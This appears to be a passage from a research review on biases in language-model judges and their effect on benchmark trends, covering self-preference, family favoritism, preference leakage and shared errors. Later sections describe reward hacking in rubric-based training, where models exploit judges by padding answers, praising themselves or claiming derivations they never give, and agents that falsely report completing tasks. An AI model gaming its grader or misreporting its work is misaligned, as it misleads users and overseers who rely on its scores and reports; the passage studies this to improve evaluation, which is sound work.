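*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's scores for human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities, and finds little agreement. τ exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, and it was 0.01 for surprise. A judge with a τ of 0.30 puts about 65% of pairs in the right order, so a real lead of 382 Elo points would appear as about 85. At a τ of 0.01, the same lead would appear as about 3, so models could learn to write far more surprising stories with almost no rise in their measured scores. These figures probably overstate how much of the lead the judge would miss, because readers disagree with each other about stories, which lowers τ even for a good judge.

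A judge may also give higher scores to text that reads as if a language model wrote it. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to score models' texts above human ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were closer to those of two human annotators, who agreed well with each other. If GPT-4o was rewarding a style typical of language models, a newer model that wrote more like a good human author could lose points for it. The effect may be stronger when the style is that of the judge itself or a closely related model.

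## Judges related to the models they score

A language-model judge sometimes scores its own answers. It may also score a model that learned from its answers or from those of a closely related model. Even without such a connection, the judge and the model may make many of the same mistakes. Any of these relations can raise a model's score, but they distort a trend only if the advantage differs between the models being compared.

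### Judges that score their own answers

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct and the largest Llama and Qwen judges chose their own, they were right 95% to 97% of the time on mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks.

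Those percentages look reassuring partly because strong models are seldom wrong. If a judge has the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and always votes for itself, 95% of its votes are correct even though it misses all of its own errors. Chen and colleagues also separately examined the pairs in which the judge was wrong and the other model was right. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of these pairs on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. More accurate models generally preferred their own wrong answers at a higher rate, though they had fewer of them.

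A judge can also choose its own wrong answer without favoring itself, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if the correct answer was 12 and the judge had answered 15, they compared how likely the judge was to choose 15 over 12 with how likely it was to choose another model's 18 over 12. They counted only the difference as self-preference.

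After this correction, 10.4% of the self-preference in earlier experiments remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior ones.

The average hides a large difference between small and large models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, the older multiple-choice test. The last column is the excess multiplied by the number of wrong answers, which gives a rough count of the votes each model gained from self-preference.

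| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Wrong answers tested | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 | 10 |

For the largest model, almost a third of the original effect remained after the correction. Llama 3.3 70B still had a similar excess of 23 points, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a negative excess. The correction may also remove too much. If some of the replacement answers came from models related to the judge, it subtracted any favoritism toward that family along with the judge's general errors.

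The general errors are the ordinary judging errors described in earlier sections. They make scores less accurate and mostly flatten a trend, but they don't affect one model in particular. Only what remains after the correction gives the judge's own answers an advantage over equally bad answers from other sources.

### Self-preference in current models

Most of the models in those two studies are old, but current models also rank their own answers unusually high. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer, so a difference in quality between answers can't explain the gap.

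All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on its win rates, Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average gap, so they were probably responding to the text rather than the model's name.

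The gap did not rise or fall with the quality of the answers. But a measure based on ranks limits how much the best model can appear to favor itself. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, and the others placed them second on average, so its gap of 0.97 was close to the largest it could have had.

Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can also depend on the scoring format. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra may grade all answers strictly, but its own less so. Compared with the other judges' scores, its raw scores would put its answers at a disadvantage in a benchmark, but its rankings would give them a large advantage.

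These gaps do not prove that the judges were wrong. If a model rates a certain test as essential for a patient, it will recommend the test in its own answer and give higher scores to other answers that recommend it. That model might be right and the other seven judges wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' verdicts.

Judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges to predict whether programs would pass particular software tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had.

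GPT-5's failures might have been harder to spot than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, and the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in all three groups that included cases from GPT-5. The ratio still doesn't prove favoritism, because the misunderstanding that caused a bug may also have kept GPT-5 from noticing it.

### Judges that score their relatives

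Companies usually release several models with related designs and training data, and a judge may favor other models in its family. A Qwen judge that prefers Qwen's answers to those of other families may be biased, but a fair judge would also prefer them if they were better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that this preference, used as a measure of bias, had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, so it mostly reflected quality.

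They instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same model family, with no judge scoring its own answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers an average win rate of 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Yi judge therefore raised Yi's win rate by about 7.6 percentage points, even though its own figure was close to 50%. The advantage was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7 points across the four families. Between two roughly equal models, that average amounts to about 47 Elo points.

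Familiar wording may explain much of related models' advantage. On average, the judge assigned each word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability it assigned one in an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the statistical link between model family and verdict by 61%. But familiarity and family are correlated, so the adjustment can't establish that familiarity causes the family effect.

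### Judges that score their students

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, it may score the student too highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and tested it with three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers.

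The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, and the teachers judged them in pairwise comparisons. The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge than with the other student's teacher. If those two win rates are W_own and W_other, the student's part of the score simplifies to

(W_own − W_other) / (W_own + W_other).

The score averages this over the two students in the pair. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is 20%. A score of zero means changing the judge makes no difference on average.

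| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The table averages the two benchmarks. On single benchmarks, scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. The highest score is what two evenly matched students would get if each won about 69% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 31% of those judged by the other teacher.

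The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't prove that those judges were fair. The measure is based on the difference between two judges, so it can't detect a bias they share. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each may favor the other's student as much as its own, and both might still favor these students over a model that learned from neither.

Leakage increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher. Li and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with human-written text or with answers from various other models, keeping the total at 30,000. They found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

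Student size also mattered, with the smallest student in each of the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series having the highest leakage score. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting, while larger ones also learn the content. Size is not the only influence, because the Qwen students in the table had higher scores than the Mistral ones despite being twice as large.

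Leakage was lower when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. Li and colleagues next tested Mistral students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The leakage score was 23.6% when those teachers judged, 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. But passing the answers through an intermediate model barely reduced leakage. When the researchers trained new students on the first students' answers, the original teachers' leakage scores were still 19% to 22%.

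The judges seemed unable to tell whose answers they were favoring. When asked to identify text by their own students, they did no better than guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, so the students had acquired recognizable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic differences, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

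### Judges that make the same mistakes

An unrelated judge may still favor models that think as it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of two models by how often they choose the same option on a multiple-choice test, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

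Suppose two models each answer half of a test correctly, and every question has four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 8%, so chance agreement is 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.40. (The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.)

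The researchers then removed the options and had nine judges mark the models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, which could alone explain this pattern. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

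In one case, the effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it scored Llama 3.1 70B at 67% and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, at 71%.

Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity to the judge causes higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. A causal effect is still plausible, because a judge is less likely to catch a mistake that it would make itself.

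This problem would get worse if models grew more alike as they improved. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the increase. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models shared many errors even across companies. They also found that judges inflated the scores of weaker models most when those models came from the same company or family as the judge.

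The best models of 2026 also share errors when they act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. The average correlation between a small open model and a leading one was 0.07.

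Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause. Mistakes in the reference labels could be part of it, since good judges would all appear to make the same error wherever a label was wrong. The three leading models disagreed with the labels on only about 8% of the pairs, and some of those labels may be mistaken. If the shared errors are real, replacing a related judge with a panel of unrelated ones offers limited protection. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that even large panels gave only about as much information as two or three independent judges.

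### From higher scores to steeper or flatter trends

None of these researchers set out to measure a trend, so what follows is inference from their results.

A related judge could distort the trend on *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle risks to children. Its panel of three judges gives Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight, because this combination agreed best with human verdicts. The panel graded Opus 4.6 itself and the newer Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%. If Opus favored both Claude models equally, the comparison between them would be fair, but their lead over other companies' models would be overstated. If Opus favored its own answers more than Fable's, the benchmark would understate the improvement from Opus to Fable.

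A judge that inflates only its own score can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose three successive models have true scores of 60, 65 and 70, and the middle model is the judge and adds 4 points to its own score. The measured scores are then 60, 69 and 70, so the two gains appear to be 9 points and 1 point, although each was 5. If the newest model is the judge, the most recent gain looks too large.

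Pombal and colleagues' results on HealthBench, the test of medical advice, show something close to this. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdicts of five models and adjusted for the judge's overall leniency. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high and OpenAI's weaker GPT-OSS-120B 1.5 points too low. It therefore widened the gap between the two by about 6 points out of 100, while none of the other 11 judges widened it by more than 2.2. The difference may be slightly exaggerated because GPT-OSS-120B was one of the five models behind the majority verdicts.

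Developers sometimes have each new model grade its own work. If self-preference grows with capability, as it did in the corrected results for Qwen2.5, progress then looks faster than it is. But a model can only give itself undeserved credit for wrong answers, and stronger models give fewer of them. In the table of Qwen models, the number of extra votes roughly doubled from the 3-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one and then stayed about level. Self-preference would therefore have exaggerated the first gain but added little to the later ones, even though the tendency kept growing.

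Judges' scores would also overstate progress if a rising share of models' training data came from the judge's family. Suppose an older model learned nothing from the judge, and a newer one of equal quality learned mostly from the judge's answers. At a leakage score of 23.6%, the judge would prefer the newer model in about 62% of comparisons, which would look like a gain of 84 Elo points. If the next model used the same share of such data, its scores would get no further boost.

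Such a rise is plausible, since many developers train on model-written text. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research showing that students keep identifiable traces of their teachers, and that repeated use of synthetic data can make later models more alike. But most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't easily calculate how much of a gain comes from leakage. That amount can also change with the judge. If a benchmark replaced an old GPT judge with a newer one closer to the students' teacher, the students' scores could rise even if the students hadn't improved.

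Leakage that raises small models' scores the most has the opposite effect on comparisons of size, because it understates the benefit of making a model larger. Suppose a company trains a small and a large model on the judge's answers, and the large one has a real lead of 200 Elo points. If leakage adds 80 points to the small model's score and 40 to the large one's, the measured lead is 160.

A judge can misscore related models without favoring them. On HealthBench, the small judge Gemma-4B scored itself 10.9 points too high and its larger relative Gemma-27B 5.8 points too high, so it understated the difference between them by about 5 points. But two Qwen judges, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, understated the same difference by more than 6 points, even though they are unrelated to Gemma. General weakness at judging is therefore a better explanation than favoritism.

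The effect of shared mistakes depends on whether the judge improves along with the models. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer, and also every wrong answer that it would have given itself. An older model is right 50% of the time and shares 30% of its errors with the judge, so it scores 65%. A newer model is right 60% of the time and shares 45% of its errors with the judge, so it scores 78%. The measured gain is 13 points, although the real gain is 10.

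That requires the newer model to make mistakes more like the judge's, which is most likely when the judge is a recent leading model. An old judge that checks answers against its own would eventually start rejecting newer models' correct answers, as Kim and colleagues found for models more accurate than the judge. Regularly replacing the judge with the latest model reduces that problem but may also lead it to accept more of the mistakes that the latest models share.

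## Models trained to satisfy a judge

In preference leakage, a model picks up a judge's habits by learning from text the judge wrote. Developers can also train a model on the judge's verdicts through reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat answers that receive a high reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Medical advice and scientific explanations can't be checked this way, so developers increasingly have a language-model judge score each answer against a rubric and use the score as the reward. This method is called rubric-based reinforcement learning, and the judge is called the training judge. Its scores can rise both because the answers improve and because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

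### How training amplifies a judge's mistakes

At each training step, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. The training judge marks every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

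The algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat an answer if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that every word of an answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm therefore has no information about which sentence earned the credit or whether it was deserved.

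Suppose four answers about a child's fever all deserve a reward of 0.4. One of them mentions dehydration in passing, and the judge wrongly credits it with explaining the signs of dehydration and gives it 0.6. The group average is then 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.087, so that answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. The model therefore learns to mention things in passing, whereas if the judge had marked all four correctly, their rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from this prompt.

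A single mistake by the judge has little effect on training, and random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts. But if the judge regularly gives credit for passing mentions, the model learns to make more of them.

Such shortcuts work because a rubric often gives as many points for an easy criterion as for a hard one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) demonstrated this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the most important advice and adding a medical term.

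### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the credit a model gained in training was undeserved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and scientific questions, once in each field with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

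Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge accepted now but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel / weight of all new credits.

If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

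| Field | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

When models were trained with the weak judge, most of the credit they gained late in training was undeserved, according to the panel. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

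The rate probably misses some undeserved credit, because one dissenting panel member keeps a credit off the list. But it also counts some credit unrelated to exploitation, since an inconsistent judge may reject a criterion at one check and accept it at the next, even if the answer has barely changed. The rate can also rise just because the model has fewer real improvements left to make. The panel's flat score is therefore clearer evidence than the rate that training had stopped helping.

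Scores on HealthBench, the test of medical advice, showed the same turning point. GPT-4.1 graded each version of the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The decline is small, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the weak judge's scores rose over those last 250 steps while the HealthBench score fell.

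The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of the mistakes, the judge credited an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, it credited a point that the answer implied but never stated. In most of the others, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim the criterion required.

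### When the rubric leaves things out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the base model, the version before this training. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the base model on 78.4%.

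| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the difference. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the number of claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they did not test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

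The judges without the rubric were not neutral either, because they were instructed to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. With different instructions, they might have chosen the trained model more often. No physicians compared the two models, so the experiment shows that two reasonable ways of judging give different results about whether the model improved, but not which is right.

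*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to a medical standard by using criteria written by physicians, though a language model still applied them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one judge, Doubao-mini, and graded the results with another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a second set of HealthBench criteria, which had been kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The second set reflects a consensus among physicians and covers, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

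Length alone does not explain the fall, since cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same. Changing how points were added up helped more, recovering about a third of the loss without rewording the criteria. The researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all of them, so a model could no longer make up for missing a crucial criterion by meeting easy ones in the same group.

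The result also depended on the subject. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In writing, both preferred the trained model almost every time. In science they disagreed: one chose the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, the other in 90%. Rubric training may have improved the writing, but a bias toward certain styles could produce the same verdicts.

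### When two judges' scores move in opposite directions

Developers often train with a weak judge because grading every practice answer with a strong one costs too much. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, and both judges graded its answers to the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard every 20 training steps.

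The training judge's score and the held-out judge's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 points to as much as 44. In a similar experiment with scientific questions, the held-out judge's score fell about 21 points from its peak.

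A fixed bias can't make two judges' scores move in opposite directions. Suppose the training judge always adds 40 points and the held-out judge always subtracts 5. If the true score falls from 35% to 30%, the training judge's score falls from 75% to 70% and the held-out judge's from 30% to 25%. The same holds for judges with constant error rates that are better than chance, because each judge's score changes by a fixed positive fraction of the real change, known as Youden's J.

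A widening gap is weaker evidence, because constant error rates can produce one. If the true score rises by 10 points, a judge with a J of 0.8 shows 8 of them and a judge with a J of 0.5 shows 5, so the gap changes by 3 points although neither judge has become less accurate. When the scores move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. (This could happen even if each judge treated every criterion as before, if the model got better on some criteria and worse on others that only one judge marks reliably.)

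The evidence suggests that the training judge made most of the errors. At step 600, it accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria, while the held-out judge accepted 48.7%. On 41.5% of the criteria, the training judge accepted and the held-out judge rejected; the reverse happened on only 2.5%. If the held-out judge was right, the training judge accepted 95% of the criteria that were met but also 81% of those that were not. Late in training, many of the model's answers also consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

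Yang and colleagues then left out a random half of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn credit every time. Peak scores changed little, but scores fell less afterwards. Between steps 400 and 600, the held-out score averaged 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% without this change, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. This supports the idea that the model had been exploiting a fixed checklist.

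A held-out judge can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may also have changed as the answers did. For example, it might have scored answers built from templates too low, which would exaggerate the decline. It might also make the same mistakes as the training judge, since leading models share many errors when judging. Both scores could then rise without any real improvement.

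Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's judgments with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, which summarizes accuracy on met and unmet criteria, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The weak training judge scored only slightly lower, at 75 to 76, though it was far easier to exploit. The answers used in this check came from versions of GPT-4, not from models trained to satisfy a judge, so the check does not show that the panel remains accurate on answers from models trained that way.

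### Planted biases and regraded answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the scoring so that they wouldn't have to work out afterwards which ones the model had exploited, as researchers must in most experiments. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, blessings or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, medical conversations from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks.

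The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight experiments. Exploitation began soonest when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. In medicine, the model began exploiting the blessing phrases around step 68 and self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, around step 460. Once exploitation started, the share of answers showing the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. A trend based on the training judge's scores could therefore look normal for hundreds of steps and then become badly misleading.

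The biases also made the models worse at their tasks. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large and easy to detect, so it may have done more damage than a typical natural bias would. A smaller bonus of 0.3 did not change which features the model found sooner.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar behavior that nobody had deliberately introduced. They first trained a small model to imitate a larger one that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize its score. They then trained the small model on rubric scores for scientific questions. It increasingly stated that its answers were complete and correct instead of supplying the content. Asked to derive a physics formula, it claimed to provide a derivation but gave none, and it received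 full marks. A model trained differently gave equations but scored only 0.648.

By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75% of the first model's answers. The same judge regraded the answers under new instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For the second model, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and the average fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

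The original judge had greatly overstated the first model's ability and so understated the difference between the two models. The difference was 6 points under the original judge and 48 points after regrading. The true difference may lie between these figures, because the researchers regraded only flagged answers. Almost all of the second model's answers kept their original scores without being regraded, so its small drop is weak evidence that the new instructions were fair to honest answers.

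The original scores had also become less useful for training. On 41% of prompts, all eight of the first model's answers got full marks. When every reward in a group is equal, the rubric score can't guide the model toward better answers or away from empty ones.

### From training judges to public benchmarks

A public benchmark usually uses a different judge from the one that trained the model, which gives some protection against mistakes the model has learned to exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the weak judge, the HealthBench scores that GPT-4.1 gave the model fell as the model got worse according to the panel. The scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in Yang and colleagues' study showed a similar decline.

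The protection can fail when the benchmark's judge favors the same traits as the training judge. One model that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained to praise itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, while a model trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge favored the habits the model had learned, but they did not test this, and Arena-Hard also measures other abilities. Judges sometimes even accept empty answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model that outscored Gemini 2.5 in Arena-Hard's creative writing category without writing better answers.

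Changing the judge offers less protection against omissions in the training rubric, because a benchmark's rubric may omit the same things. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubric goes to rewarding answers for including something. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench, training raised the score from 21.2% to 30.8%, but the panel, judging without the rubric, rated the answers' overall quality slightly lower, at 4.41 out of 7 instead of 4.64. The HealthBench results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show the same pattern.

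HealthBench's penalty for long answers would remove most of that gain, shrinking it from 9.6 points to about 1.4. The base model's answers averaged 2,067 characters and the trained model's averaged 3,444, so the penalty would take about 0.4 points from the base model and 8.6 from the trained one. However, a length penalty would not lower the score of a short answer that omits the crucial advice.

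Training on a rubric can also produce gains that other judges confirm. Bansal and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined a rubric score with a direct measure of whether each query found the answer. The searches improved, and two independent judges that did not use the rubric gave the model slightly higher scores. The direct measure probably helped, because a query that scored well on the rubric but did not find the answer would have received a smaller reward.

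None of these experiments tests whether rubric training has inflated the scores of released commercial models. The trained models have only 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and outsiders usually don't know which judges and rubrics a company used. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of leading models now penalize long HealthBench answers, so evaluators evidently consider length a problem for those models too.

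Some comparisons with released models are still hard to trust. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters that matched GPT-5 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, even when the judge gave no credit for mere claims. They had trained it on almost 17,000 other questions from the benchmark, with rewards based on those questions' rubrics, which mainly check whether an answer covers certain points. The model may have become as good as GPT-5 at covering such points without becoming as good at explaining the research. If a company adds similar training between two releases, part of the newer model's gain on such a benchmark could also come from covering rubric points better rather than explaining research better.

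## Judging whether an agent completed its task

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by clicking through a website to book a flight. A judge has to decide from a record of the agent's actions, called a trajectory, whether the flight was booked. The trajectory may include every click, a screenshot of every page, the agent's reasoning and its closing message to the user. Some benchmarks instead use a program to check a database for the booking, but someone has to write that program for each task, and outsiders usually can't inspect a live website's database.

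An agent's trajectory can run to hundreds of steps, so many judges see only part of it, such as the last screenshot, a sample of screenshots or a summary. They then rely on the agent's own account of the steps they didn't see, which can be false.

### How a false report becomes a pass

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to filter a list in an office application. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although it had applied no filter. The judge read that reasoning alongside the list of actions, repeated the claim in its own reasoning and passed the agent. In another case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

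Judges are more easily misled when an agent confidently reports false success than when it admits failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,730 failed customer-service conversations by eight models. In a typical false report, the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. The share of failures with a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani then had five models judge a sample of the conversations. The judges rated a failure that the agent had reported as a success as more complete than one it had admitted in 70% to 82% of pairs.

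Hiding the closing message helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated a real success above a falsely reported one in 58% of pairs when it saw the whole conversation and in 64% without the closing message. Guessing would score 50%, and no other judge did better than 64%.

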